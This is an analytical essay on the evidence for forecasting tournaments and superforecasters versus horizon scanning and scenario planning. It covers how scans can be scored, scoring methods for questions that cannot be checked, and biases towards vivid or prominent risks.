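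Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The team averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores, so being right early counted for more than being right only on the last day. Volunteers who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. The most accurate also had their names listed on a leaderboard.

After the first year, the team put its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five groups of 12 and called them "superforecasters". In the second year they pulled further ahead, whereas their scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had mostly been lucky. In the first week of a question, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 for ordinary teams. In the last week they averaged 0.07, compared with 0.16.

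Individual skill doesn't explain all of this gap. The superforecasters also worked with able colleagues, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. But Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which is evidence of lasting skill. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, also describes forecasting skill as surprisingly consistent over time. Forecasters who scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to do better.

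Tetlock and colleagues state that, over four years and more than 400 questions, their average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of IARPA's official control group, the rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is always 80% confident in her answer has an average Brier score of 0.32. To get a score 25% lower, she would have to be 86% confident and right 86% of the time. A score 70% lower would require both figures to be about 95%, so it does not mean being right 70% more often. These are still big improvements, and they came on questions that many people had thought nobody could forecast well.

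The comparison with intelligence analysts has attracted the most attention. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' prediction market on 139 questions in the third year. That method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. The common claim that superforecasters beat analysts with access to secret information by 30% therefore overstates the result.

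Some of the advantage probably came from how the project combined its forecasts. Arb points out that the project also ran a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The method that won by 34.7% gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The researchers chose it after seeing the scores, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. Some analysts may also have been forecasting outside their own field, such as a Horn of Africa specialist predicting the price of the rouble, but it is unclear how many.

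Arb found surprisingly few studies that compared good forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. So the tournaments give strong evidence that some people and methods forecast better than others, but much weaker evidence that skilled amateurs should replace experts. An organisation could also use scoring to find out which of its experts to trust.

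### Probability training against scenario training

The Good Judgment Project also ran an experiment that bears directly on the choice between forecasting and scenarios. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to one of three conditions. Some got no training, some got about 45 minutes of training in probabilistic reasoning, and the rest got a scenario module of the same length. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to discuss questions in a team. (A fourth group traded in a prediction market, and the paper leaves out its results.)

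In the probability module, people learned to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other biases. In the scenario module, they learned to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and avoid telling incoherent stories or predicting too much change. Everyone then answered the same forecasting questions.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy. Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training beat no training and that probability training beat scenario training, though the second difference was less certain (p = 0.026). The average Brier scores from the first year show how small the differences were:

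| Forecasters | First week of question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

By the last week, working in a team had made more difference than either kind of training. The advantage of probability training over scenario training may not be real. Some of the same researchers later analysed a smaller group of first-year forecasters, all of whom had attempted more than 30 questions, and found improvements of 10% from probability training and 11% from scenario training, which was not a significant difference. The team merged the modules after the first year, so the two kinds of training can't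 be compared in later years. The merged training continued to help, with improvements of 6% to 12% a year.

The experiment therefore supports teaching people about probability, but it isn't evidence that scenario planning fails. If anything, 45 minutes of thinking about alternative futures made people better forecasters. But the scenario module also taught some probability, such as checking that the chances of rival outcomes don't add up to more than 100%, so the experiment didn't cleanly compare scenario planning with probability training.

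The study also didn't test scenario planners' main claims, which are that scenario training helps people notice dangers they weren't asked about and helps organisations write plans that would hold up in several futures. The researchers gave the volunteers a set of questions and scored only their probabilities. To test those claims, researchers would have to assign whole planning groups at random and follow them for years.

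### Questions between 10% and 90%

The tournament's questions were also unlike most questions about new technological risks. IARPA wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones, so it avoided the nearly impossible and the very easy. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, which almost nobody can predict better than chance. Almost everyone would correctly answer no if asked whether a nuclear war will kill more than 100 million people tomorrow, and the 10–90% probability range excluded such easy questions.

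Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. One difficulty is that the Brier score barely changes when a forecaster misjudges a small probability. If the true chance is 50% and she says 70%, her expected score gets worse by 0.08. If the true chance is 1% and she says 3%, it gets worse by only 0.0008, even though her estimate is three times the true risk. The lack of feedback that Goodwin and Wright described is another difficulty.

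Nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the benefit disappears. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb thinks forecasting tournaments are irrelevant to extreme risks. In an exchange with him in 2022, Tetlock and colleagues conceded that no one had ever tested whether their way of selecting and training forecasters produced teams that could handle such risks. Karger, Tetlock and Pavel Atanasov were then starting studies of how well superforecasters and subject experts could judge indicators of existential risk.

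Their main suggestion is to forecast fairly common events that might give early warning of rare ones. For example, a small clash in the South China Sea might signal that a much larger war is becoming more likely. This is sensible, but one of the tournament's own questions shows how hard it can be. On 1 September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at the base rate of about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed, but on 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death.

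The trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on this question, about what a forecaster would get for giving the event a 15% chance. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31. One bad score proves little, but the question also had a larger problem. A fisherman's fight with a coastguard crew is weak evidence of whether two navies are heading for war. If forecasters are to give early warning of rare disasters, someone has to write questions whose answers help predict those disasters, and the tournaments didn't test how well anyone can do that.

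### Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

Accurate forecasts help only if they change what somebody does. If a government would start stockpiling vaccines once the estimated chance of an outbreak passed 10%, correcting the estimate from 3% to 6% would not change its decision. Correcting it from 8% to 12% would lead the government to start stockpiling, which could make a large difference.

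Supporters sometimes claim large benefits from more accurate forecasts without showing that they would change decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes Jason Matheny, the RAND Corporation executive who earlier ran IARPA, as saying that improving the accuracy of forecasts by a percentage point would be worth "tens of billions of dollars", given that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. His estimate holds only if a small gain in accuracy saves a similar share of the cost, and he gives no example of a decision that would have gone differently.

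The US intelligence agencies made little use of the methods they had paid to develop. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovation in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed national security professionals to find out why the agencies hadn't systematically put crowd forecasts into their reports. The paper's explanations are bureaucratic politics, ignorance about the forecasting platforms and decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. The last explanation complicates the argument about hidden probabilities, because officials may well rely on such judgements and still not want to see them written down.

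Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, is sympathetic to forecasting but says the tournament's forecasts were "essentially ignored" in the policy process. He doubts publishing more of them would help, because policy-makers could pick the ones that suit them. He suggests that forecasters could feed early-warning systems or estimate how likely each proposed policy is to succeed. For example, if a government is considering sending weapons to an ally, they could estimate how many weapons will arrive, how many units will learn to use them, and whether the enemy will then retreat.

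This would force officials to say what they expect a policy to achieve, which would be useful even if the forecasts were mediocre. But Spokojny expects officials to resist outsiders who intrude on their territory, and he notes that nobody has rigorously tested conditional forecasts like these. He concedes that forecasting may turn out to be "more of a parlor game than a viable method of improving policymaking".

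### The 2026 dispute over funding

In spring 2026, this argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to use evidence to decide how to do the most good. The critic had been the top-ranked forecaster for about a year on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, and had also won tens of thousands of dollars on a real-money market. He argued that donors in the movement had given close to $100 million to forecasting, had achieved little with it, and should stop funding it.

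He complained that forecasters had a tool and were looking for a problem to use it on. He compared forecasting with other causes the same donors support, whose backers can point to hens no longer in cages or to some 200,000 lives saved from malaria. He argued that if forecasts were useful, more of the money would go to teams answering important questions and less to building platforms. He thought forecasting had survived because it was part of the movement's culture and felt productive, though it was mostly a game.

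The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which he founded with Tetlock and others, declared his interest in his reply and agreed with many of the criticisms. He said the impact so far had been "far from the dream I've long had for it", but that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies, advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at government agencies. He said he couldn't publish most of the details because the work was confidential.

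The public evidence he offered was mainly citations in reports for policy-makers and in newspapers such as the *New York Times*. He gave one example of a decision, in which Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, invited proposals for better tests of AI systems, partly because forecasters in one of the institute's tournaments expected AI systems to outgrow most existing tests within a few years. The grantmaker cites the tournament in its public announcement, so outsiders can check at least that much. However, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it had also funded research by Tetlock and Mellers, so it was already sympathetic to this kind of work.

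He thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks and with organisations that publish data, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. This is reasonable, since few research organisations could show results as concrete as a count of lives saved, and the supporters of horizon scanning haven't done so either. But it only explains why evidence might be missing, and doesn't provide any. One commenter objected that even proof of influence would not be enough, because forecasts can make a decision worse.

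The critic's evidence was also thin. He didn't itemise the $100 million, and he argued mainly that he couldn't see any results, which is to be expected whether forecasting is useless or its users keep it secret. Neither man could point to a comparison of similar decisions made with and without forecasts. A researcher who helps run a platform for predicting the results of social science studies wrote in the comments that she didn't know of any randomised trials on this, but was working on one.

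## Can a horizon scan be scored?

Sceptics object that a horizon scan's list of possibilities cannot be wrong, because if none has happened after ten years, the panel can say they still might.

The objection holds for a single issue but not for a whole list. A panel that publishes 20 issues and drops 60 is claiming that the 20 deserve more attention. Anyone who keeps both lists can later check whether the published issues came to matter more often than the dropped ones. If they didn't, the panel chose no better than chance.

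### What to measure

Precision is the share of listed issues that later came to matter. Recall is the share of important developments that appeared on the list. A panel needs both, because it could get perfect precision by listing one near-certainty, or very high recall by listing everything anyone could think of. Lead time is the gap between an issue's appearance on the list and the date when most people in the field recognised it. It matters because an accurate warning is not much use if it comes too late to act on.

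A scan should also be compared with a list that takes little effort to make. Someone with a newspaper archive could list the 20 most discussed new technologies of a given year in an afternoon. The expert workshop added nothing if that list would have done as well.

Suppose a panel collects 80 candidate issues and lists 20 of them. Ten years later, judges decide that 8 of the listed issues and 12 of the 60 rejected ones have become important. They also find 10 important developments that nobody had submitted, for a total of 30.

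| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the shortlist | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Share of rejected issues that mattered | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| Recall of the shortlist | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Recall of the long list | 20 of 30 | 67% |

With these figures, organisers can grade the collecting and the selecting separately. Since 20 of the 80 candidates came to matter, a random selection of 20 would have included 5 of them on average. The panel found 8, but a random selection would include 8 or more about 7% of the time, so organisers would need to pool several scans of this size before drawing a firm conclusion.

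The panel considered 12 of the missed developments and rejected them, so the organisers might review how participants score and discuss issues. Nobody submitted another 10, and finding those would take different participants or a wider search, not better scoring. The organisers can only distinguish these two kinds of miss if they keep the rejected candidates, with descriptions clear enough for an outsider to grade years later.

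Comparing the panel's list with another list could change the verdict. If 20 issues taken from that year's newspapers had also included 8 important developments, and 7 of those were on the panel's list, the panel would have given its readers only one important development that they couldn't have got from the newspapers.

### Estimating what nobody listed

Recall is hard to measure because someone has to count the important developments that the scan missed. Instead of waiting ten years, organisers can roughly estimate how many issues there are by running two independent panels and counting the issues that both identify. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

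Suppose two panels each list 20 issues, and 5 issues appear on both lists. The first panel listed a quarter of the second panel's issues, which suggests that it found about a quarter of all the issues. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 20 / 5 = 80. Together the panels listed 35 different issues, so about 45 would remain unlisted.

This calculation assumes that the second panel is no more likely to find the issues the first panel found than to find any others. In practice, both panels tend to find the prominent issues. If there are 160 issues, 40 prominent and 120 obscure, and each panel picks 14 prominent and 6 obscure ones at random, the expected overlap is 14 × 14 / 40 + 6 × 6 / 120, or about 5.2. The formula then gives about 77 issues, less than half the true number.

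So it is safer to read the estimate as a minimum count of the issues such panels might list, many of which will never matter. But it can be too high if the panels describe the same issue differently and nobody notices.

### What reviews of past scans found

Conservation biologists have made one of the more systematic attempts to check a scan. In *Ten Years On*, the organisers of an annual scan used the scientific literature and news coverage to review the 15 topics from their first one, in 2009. They judged that five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. Precision was therefore 33% if only widespread effects count, or 73% if moderate effects count too. Soon after the scan, 77% of respondents at 12 conservation organisations hadn't heard of the microplastics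 issue, which is some evidence that the scan identified it early. But the review covered only the listed topics, so it can't show what the panel missed.

The same group now reviews a past scan every year, though less thoroughly. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, discusses six issues from 2016 without scoring them. Six chosen examples can show that a scan sometimes anticipates things, but not how often it does.

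The most informative figures come from medicine. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) evaluated the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre as if it were a diagnostic test, comparing its predictions about new health technologies with experts' opinions of the technologies' impact three to five years later. The centre had picked out 71% of the technologies that experts judged to have had an impact (recall), but only 14% of its picks were among them (precision).

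The centre's precision was 14%, while only about 2% of the technologies it passed over came to matter, so its picks were about seven times as likely to matter. The figures also imply that about 6% of all the technologies had an impact, which is the precision a random choice would have had. The recall figure is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%, because so few technologies turned out to be important. It also covers only technologies about which the centre had made a prediction, so it measures how well the centre selected from the technologies it had collected, not how well it collected them.

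*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined 338 technologies that a Spanish health scan had identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the scan's main sources, 31% of the technologies had later received a full official assessment, in every case three years after the scan identified them. Figures for lead time are rare, but this one is harder to interpret than earlier checks. The scan exists partly to help officials choose what to assess, so it may have prompted some of the assessments that count as its successes.

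In *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025) examined a programme in Singapore that had identified 1,703 medical technologies and assessed 20 in depth. They found that 14 of the 20 belonged to the ten top trends named by a Canadian agency in 2022. They take this as a sign that the programme finds relevant technologies, but it shows agreement between two agencies, which might have read the same news. If the Canadian list had been a cheaper alternative to the scan, a 70% overlap would suggest that the scan had added little.

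None of these reviews reports how well a list made from press coverage at the time would have done. So there is evidence that scanners can pick out important issues more often than chance would, but hardly any that a scan does better than reading the newspapers. Poor record-keeping makes such comparisons harder. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out that there is no standard guidance on how scanners should report the way they identified, selected and prioritised their items.

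### Vague entries and generous judges

Many of the words in an issue's description are vague enough to fit whatever happened. A judge could score the 2020 bioengineering scan's entry on protein engineering as a success because it identified the general danger, or as a miss because it didn't identify the weakness in biosecurity software that was discovered later.

The 2016 conservation scan has a similar problem, since one of its issues was artificial superintelligence. In their retrospective, Sutherland and colleagues say the issue developed rapidly and discuss how conservationists now use AI to identify species and analyse sound recordings. If the claim was that AI would become important to conservation, it was a success, but these uses don't show whether superintelligence had arrived.

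Broad issues have an advantage in scoring, as they do in the panel's own voting. "Regulation of bioengineering", an example from Wintle and colleagues, was almost certain to come true in some form. Scenario writers make more detailed predictions, which is partly why people have been able to grade AI 2027, a story about advanced AI with dated events, claim by claim.

Scanners could deal with much of this by stating, when they publish each issue, what would have to happen for it to count as having mattered. For the protein entry, they might have written that by 2030 a published study would show an AI-designed toxin passing the checks of a company that makes DNA to order. The issue would then be something like a resolvable question, with the usual drawback that a narrow rule can miss what its writers cared about. An easier option is to grade the general danger and the mechanism separately and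 publish both grades.

Judges can also make a scan's score too generous. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, so a judge who knows that microplastics became a major concern will easily find the warning in an old paragraph. The conservation scanners were also grading their own work. It would be better to give outside judges a shuffled mix of listed issues, rejected issues and issues from a comparison list, without saying which was which. The judges would still have hindsight, but it would no longer favour the scan over the alternatives.

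### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

A scan may look wrong because people acted on its warning. The 2016 conservation scan warned that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans such fishing for at least 16 years. The warning was a false alarm if graded on whether the harm happened, but a success if graded on whether governments thought the danger worth a treaty.

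Sutherland and colleagues say that nobody can determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it. Simpson and colleagues raise the same problem in medicine, where early warning systems exist largely to control how new technologies spread. A system that did this well would reduce the impact of the technologies it flagged, which would lower its measured precision.

Probability estimates are also hard to score when people act to reduce the risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), who reviewed 67 estimates of how likely various global catastrophes are, note that people who take a threat more seriously may do more to reduce it. They generally read such estimates as assuming "business as usual", with people continuing to reduce risks about as much as they did when the estimate was made. Once people change course, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A forecaster can avoid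 this problem by estimating the chance that the harm will actually happen, allowing for the chance that someone prevents it. Horizon scanners usually don't say which of the two they mean when they list a risk.

Scanners shouldn't get credit for averting every predicted disaster that doesn't happen. Judges could check whether the early steps toward the disaster took place, such as the ice retreating and fleets showing interest in going north. They could also look for evidence that someone acted because of the warning, such as an official citing the scan. If the early steps never took place and nobody acted, the judges should record a miss.

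### Waiting for the answer

Scans often look ten years ahead or more, and by then the participants may no longer be involved. The delay slows feedback and also damages the incentives that scoring depends on. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that when forecasters value earlier payment more and receive their scores when the event occurs, every payment scheme that otherwise rewards honest forecasts stops doing so.

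Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of an accident within ten years. For simplicity, assume that the accident will come after one year if it comes at all. She is paid after one year if it happens and after ten if it doesn't. If she discounts future money by 5% a year, a dollar is worth about 95 cents to her in the first case and 61 cents in the second. She therefore cares more about her score if the accident happens, and under any proper scoring rule her best answer is 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.61), or about 28%.

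Catastrophes distort incentives in the opposite direction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If payment comes at the end of the quarter, the respondent can collect it only if the firm survives, so she does best by saying zero. An expert forecasting a global catastrophe has much the same incentive, because a bonus would be worth little afterward.

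Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that anyone will check a given answer. So if checking every answer is too expensive, a panel could put probabilities on all 80 candidates, and the organisers could then pay for a careful investigation of ten chosen at random. This doesn't help with an issue that won't resolve for 30 years.

### Testing the experts instead

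When nobody can check experts' answers to the important questions, the organisers can still test the experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke (not the essayist quoted earlier on how disasters arise) developed the best-known method. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.

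Cooke's method then weights each expert by her calibration and by how informative her ranges are. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine of every ten true values. If four of ten fall outside, she gets a very low calibration score, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 1% of the time. (The full method also checks whether the true values fall evenly on both sides of her middle estimates.) Informativeness matters because an expert could capture nearly every true value by giving very wide ranges. The organisers multiply the two scores, usually give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a threshold, and combine the remaining experts' answers to the real questions.

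Researchers have tested the method by computing the weights from some of the test questions and checking the combined answers on the rest. The weighted answers have generally done better than a simple average of the same experts' answers, though statisticians have disputed how large and reliable the improvement is. These tests can only check estimates of quantities whose true values became available, so the organisers have to assume that someone who is good at the test questions is also good at questions that never resolve.

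That assumption is harder to defend for a horizon scan. Organisers could, for example, ask participants to predict how many papers on a new technique will appear next year, and give more weight to the votes of those who do well. This might improve the selection of issues but would do little for their collection, because a participant who submits the one issue nobody else has noticed may be very poor at estimating numerical ranges.

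### Rewarding agreement with a skilled group

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need the true answer. Organisers divide forecasters at random into two groups, and everyone estimates, say, the chance that an engineered pathogen will cause a pandemic this century. The organisers then reward the members of each group according to how close their group's median is to the other group's. The groups can't consult each other, so a forecaster who expects the other group to look honestly for the right answer has good reason to look for it too.

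Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), using questions whose answers they could check. As Lehmann describes the experiment, 1,284 people recruited online did ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no reward for accuracy, rewards under a proper scoring rule, or rewards for predicting what a team of superforecasters had said. The people predicting the superforecasters were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the people who received no reward for accuracy. In a second study, the researchers used the method to estimate how different policies affected COVID-19 deaths, which nobody could check directly.

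This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the experiment didn't test the full method, in which two groups predict each other's answers. Ordinary participants predicted the answers of a separate team of superforecasters, who were already known to be good and were themselves scored in the ordinary way against real outcomes. Participants may well have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. With a question about the year 2100, both groups would be guessing about each other, and neither could be scored against a real outcome.

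Other evidence is mixed. In a 2025 study of low-probability events cited by Lehmann, Atanasov and colleagues scored people against a combination of everyone's estimates, which improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. In a study of Australian box office takings, people rewarded for getting close to the group's median did better than random guessing. They did much worse than they did on other questions scored against real results, though those questions may have been easier. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, mainly because participants struggle to understand how their answers affect their pay.

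Skill at predicting other people's estimates may also be a misleading sign of accuracy. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and predicted one another's estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth for predicting others put the chance at 0.4%, compared with 7% in the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who understood the opposing arguments best saw less risk. But people often assume that others think as they do, so those with typical views will predict others well without any special insight. If most participants gave low estimates, those who did so would tend to predict others better even if the true risk were high.

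In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring to judge long-range scenarios as well as probabilities, and to judge which forecasting questions are worth asking. A scan's organisers could similarly reward one panel for predicting how another would rate its issues.

Any reward for agreement can discourage participants in a horizon scan from mentioning what only they know. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which two players see the same picture and win if they give it the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Comparing the medians of whole groups weakens this incentive but may not remove it. A participant who knows of an obscure technique in her own laboratory would still have reason to leave it out if her reward depended on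 what another panel was likely to list. Organisers could avoid this by first collecting issues without rewarding agreement, then using reciprocal scoring only for the probabilities people assign to them.

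## Do scans and question lists favour risks that are already prominent?

A risk is salient if it is prominent or vivid in people's minds, regardless of how likely it is. If a horizon scan returned mostly salient risks, it would tell its readers little that they couldn't learn from the news. Forecasting has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the questions and may choose ones about salient risks.

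### How salience gets into a scan

Bias towards prominent risks can first enter when organisers choose participants, who can submit only what they know about. If 5% of the specialists in a field know of an obscure danger, a panel of 38 people from that field has an 86% chance of including someone who knows of it. If the panel instead has two people from that field and two from each of 18 others, the chance falls to about 10%. A broad panel covers more subjects, but it is more likely to pick up only what most specialists in each field already know.

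Participants also draw on what they have recently read. Wright and Goodwin describe a pattern that the scenario planning writer O'Brien called "future myopia", in which people building scenarios keep returning to exchange rates, interest rates and whatever the media have been covering, such as terrorism. They attribute the media's influence to availability bias, the tendency to think an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. News coverage is a poor guide to new dangers partly because it follows disasters. Journalists had written little about likely attacks inside the United States before 11 September, but analysed the causes at length afterwards. The evidence for future myopia comes from observing business workshops rather than from an experiment, and the problem may be smaller in scans where participants are asked for novel issues.

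Scoring issues for novelty should help scans avoid favouring prominent risks, but plausibility and impact count too, and a familiar danger may well seem stronger on both. The 2020 bioengineering scan combined all three in one score, so nobody can tell how much weight novelty received.

Averaging can also hide an issue that only one person understands. If one specialist in a panel of 25 gives an issue a z-score of 3 and everyone else gives it 0, the average is 0.12. Discussion may raise that score if the specialist is persuasive, or lower it if she gives way to the majority. Discussion brought the group closer to the truth when one expert's wild estimate distorted the average for the starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, but in a horizon scan the person who disagrees with everyone may be the only one who has noticed a risk.

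### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Several experiments show that vivid detail affects judgements of probability, even among professionals. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though the two events together can't be likelier than the suspension alone.

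Tversky and Kahneman reported the same effect in 1983 for a question about oil and for one that asked 245 Canadian undergraduates to estimate the chance of a flood. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Bare event | Average | Event with a cause or companion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and relations are suspended | 0.47% |
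| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |

Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The story about Poland may have reminded analysts of a route to a crisis that the other group had overlooked. In that case, the lower estimate may have been the worse one, and the experiment would support using scenarios. This reading has some independent support. Wright and Goodwin cite 1978 research on how people struggle to list everything that could make a system fail, a tendency its authors called "out of sight, out of mind".

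Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it can't be larger than the first. Forgetting can't explain this error, because the same people answered both questions. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the narrower description feel more likely.

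Another of their experiments more closely resembles a scan's entries on misuse. Students ranked possible findings of a police investigation by probability. On average, they ranked "killed one of his employees" as less probable than "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". In similar problems, adding a motive tended to raise the judged probability when the motive was plausible but not obvious. A scan's organisers ask for plausible and novel issues, so they may be asking for the kind of detail that has this effect.

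Asking how many of 100 men fitted each description, instead of what percentage, cut the share of students who made the error to 25%. Also asking them to estimate first how many of the men were over 55 cut it to 11%. The organisers of a scan could use both techniques if they wanted probabilities from their panel.

### When Canada's futures added up to 158%

Tetlock tested something closer to scenario planning. The forecasters in his long-running study of political experts included "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and were usually more accurate. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up, held around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence.

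On the simple question, the experts' probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the possible futures into many branches, each with a different combination of election and referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. When the experts gave each branch its own probability, the total averaged 158%, and 209% among the foxes.

Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% doesn't necessarily restore accuracy. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it doesn't. After the exercise, her branches add up to 60% for a break-up and 98% for staying together. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 38% and 62%, so she has nearly doubled her estimate of a break-up without learning anything new. Since the country stayed together, her Brier score worsens from 0.08 to about 0.29. Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes,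 whose accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level even after they had adjusted their numbers.

The economics website Econlib (2006) adds that Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, and that the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Foxes working on their own specialism were the most affected, while hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. This is awkward for scanners and forecasters, since both want open-minded people who know the subject.

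The loss of accuracy is less conclusive than the impossible totals, such as 158%, which are wrong whatever happens. An exercise that makes people take dramatic change more seriously will look bad whenever the change doesn't come. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and the same exercise would have looked good if Canada had broken up. The Good Judgment Project's scenario module warned volunteers about impossible totals and slightly improved their accuracy, so people may be able to imagine alternatives without making this mistake.

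### From probabilities to lists

These experiments are good evidence against taking someone's probability estimate at face value when they have just spent an afternoon on a detailed scenario, but weaker evidence that a scan's list of risks is badly chosen.

A scan's list depends on how issues score relative to one another. If reading a story makes a participant add 100 points to every issue, her average also rises by 100 and every z-score stays the same. The ranking changes only if some issues gain more than others. This could easily happen, because a story about a terrorist with a stolen technique has a villain and a plot, which the slow decline of a laboratory's safety habits lacks. But Tversky, Kahneman and Tetlock measured probability judgements, and none of these experiments tested which issues a panel would choose.

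Vividness is also different from prominence. The experiments suggest that a well-told story might push a risk too far up the list, and that risk could involve a technique that hardly anyone has heard of. Comparing a scan with a list drawn from the newspapers would test for a bias towards familiar risks, but could miss a bias towards vivid ones.

Organisers could test whether storytelling raises an issue's score with little extra work in the first round of scoring. They could write two versions of each issue, one that only names the development and one that also explains who might misuse it and how. Each participant would see a random half of the issues in the short version and the rest in the full version. If the full versions scored much higher, the storytelling would be affecting the list. Some of the difference might still be justified, because a good account of the mechanism gives participants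 more evidence about the risk.

### How scanners try to resist

Scanners know about these problems and have added safeguards to their procedures. The simplest is to ask for novel issues, but this may not produce them. In the 2020 scan, most participants had already heard of the typical issue on the final list. The instruction may still have worked, because the 63 issues that missed the list may have been even better known. Participants marked which issues they had heard of, so anyone with the organisers' records could check this.

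Rejecting familiar issues also has a drawback, because a well-known danger can still receive too little attention. In 2019, a panel looking for new issues could reasonably have rejected "a pandemic caused by a respiratory virus" as too familiar. If a scan rejects prominent risks, some other process needs to monitor them.

CSER also recommends a panel that is diverse in discipline, profession, geography, culture, experience of policy-making and prior beliefs, in the hope that members will know different things and challenge one another's assumptions. Even a diverse group can fall into groupthink, where members stop questioning an emerging consensus, so in its guide CSER advises organisers to secretly brief some participants to play devil's advocate, as the organisers of the 2020 scan did.

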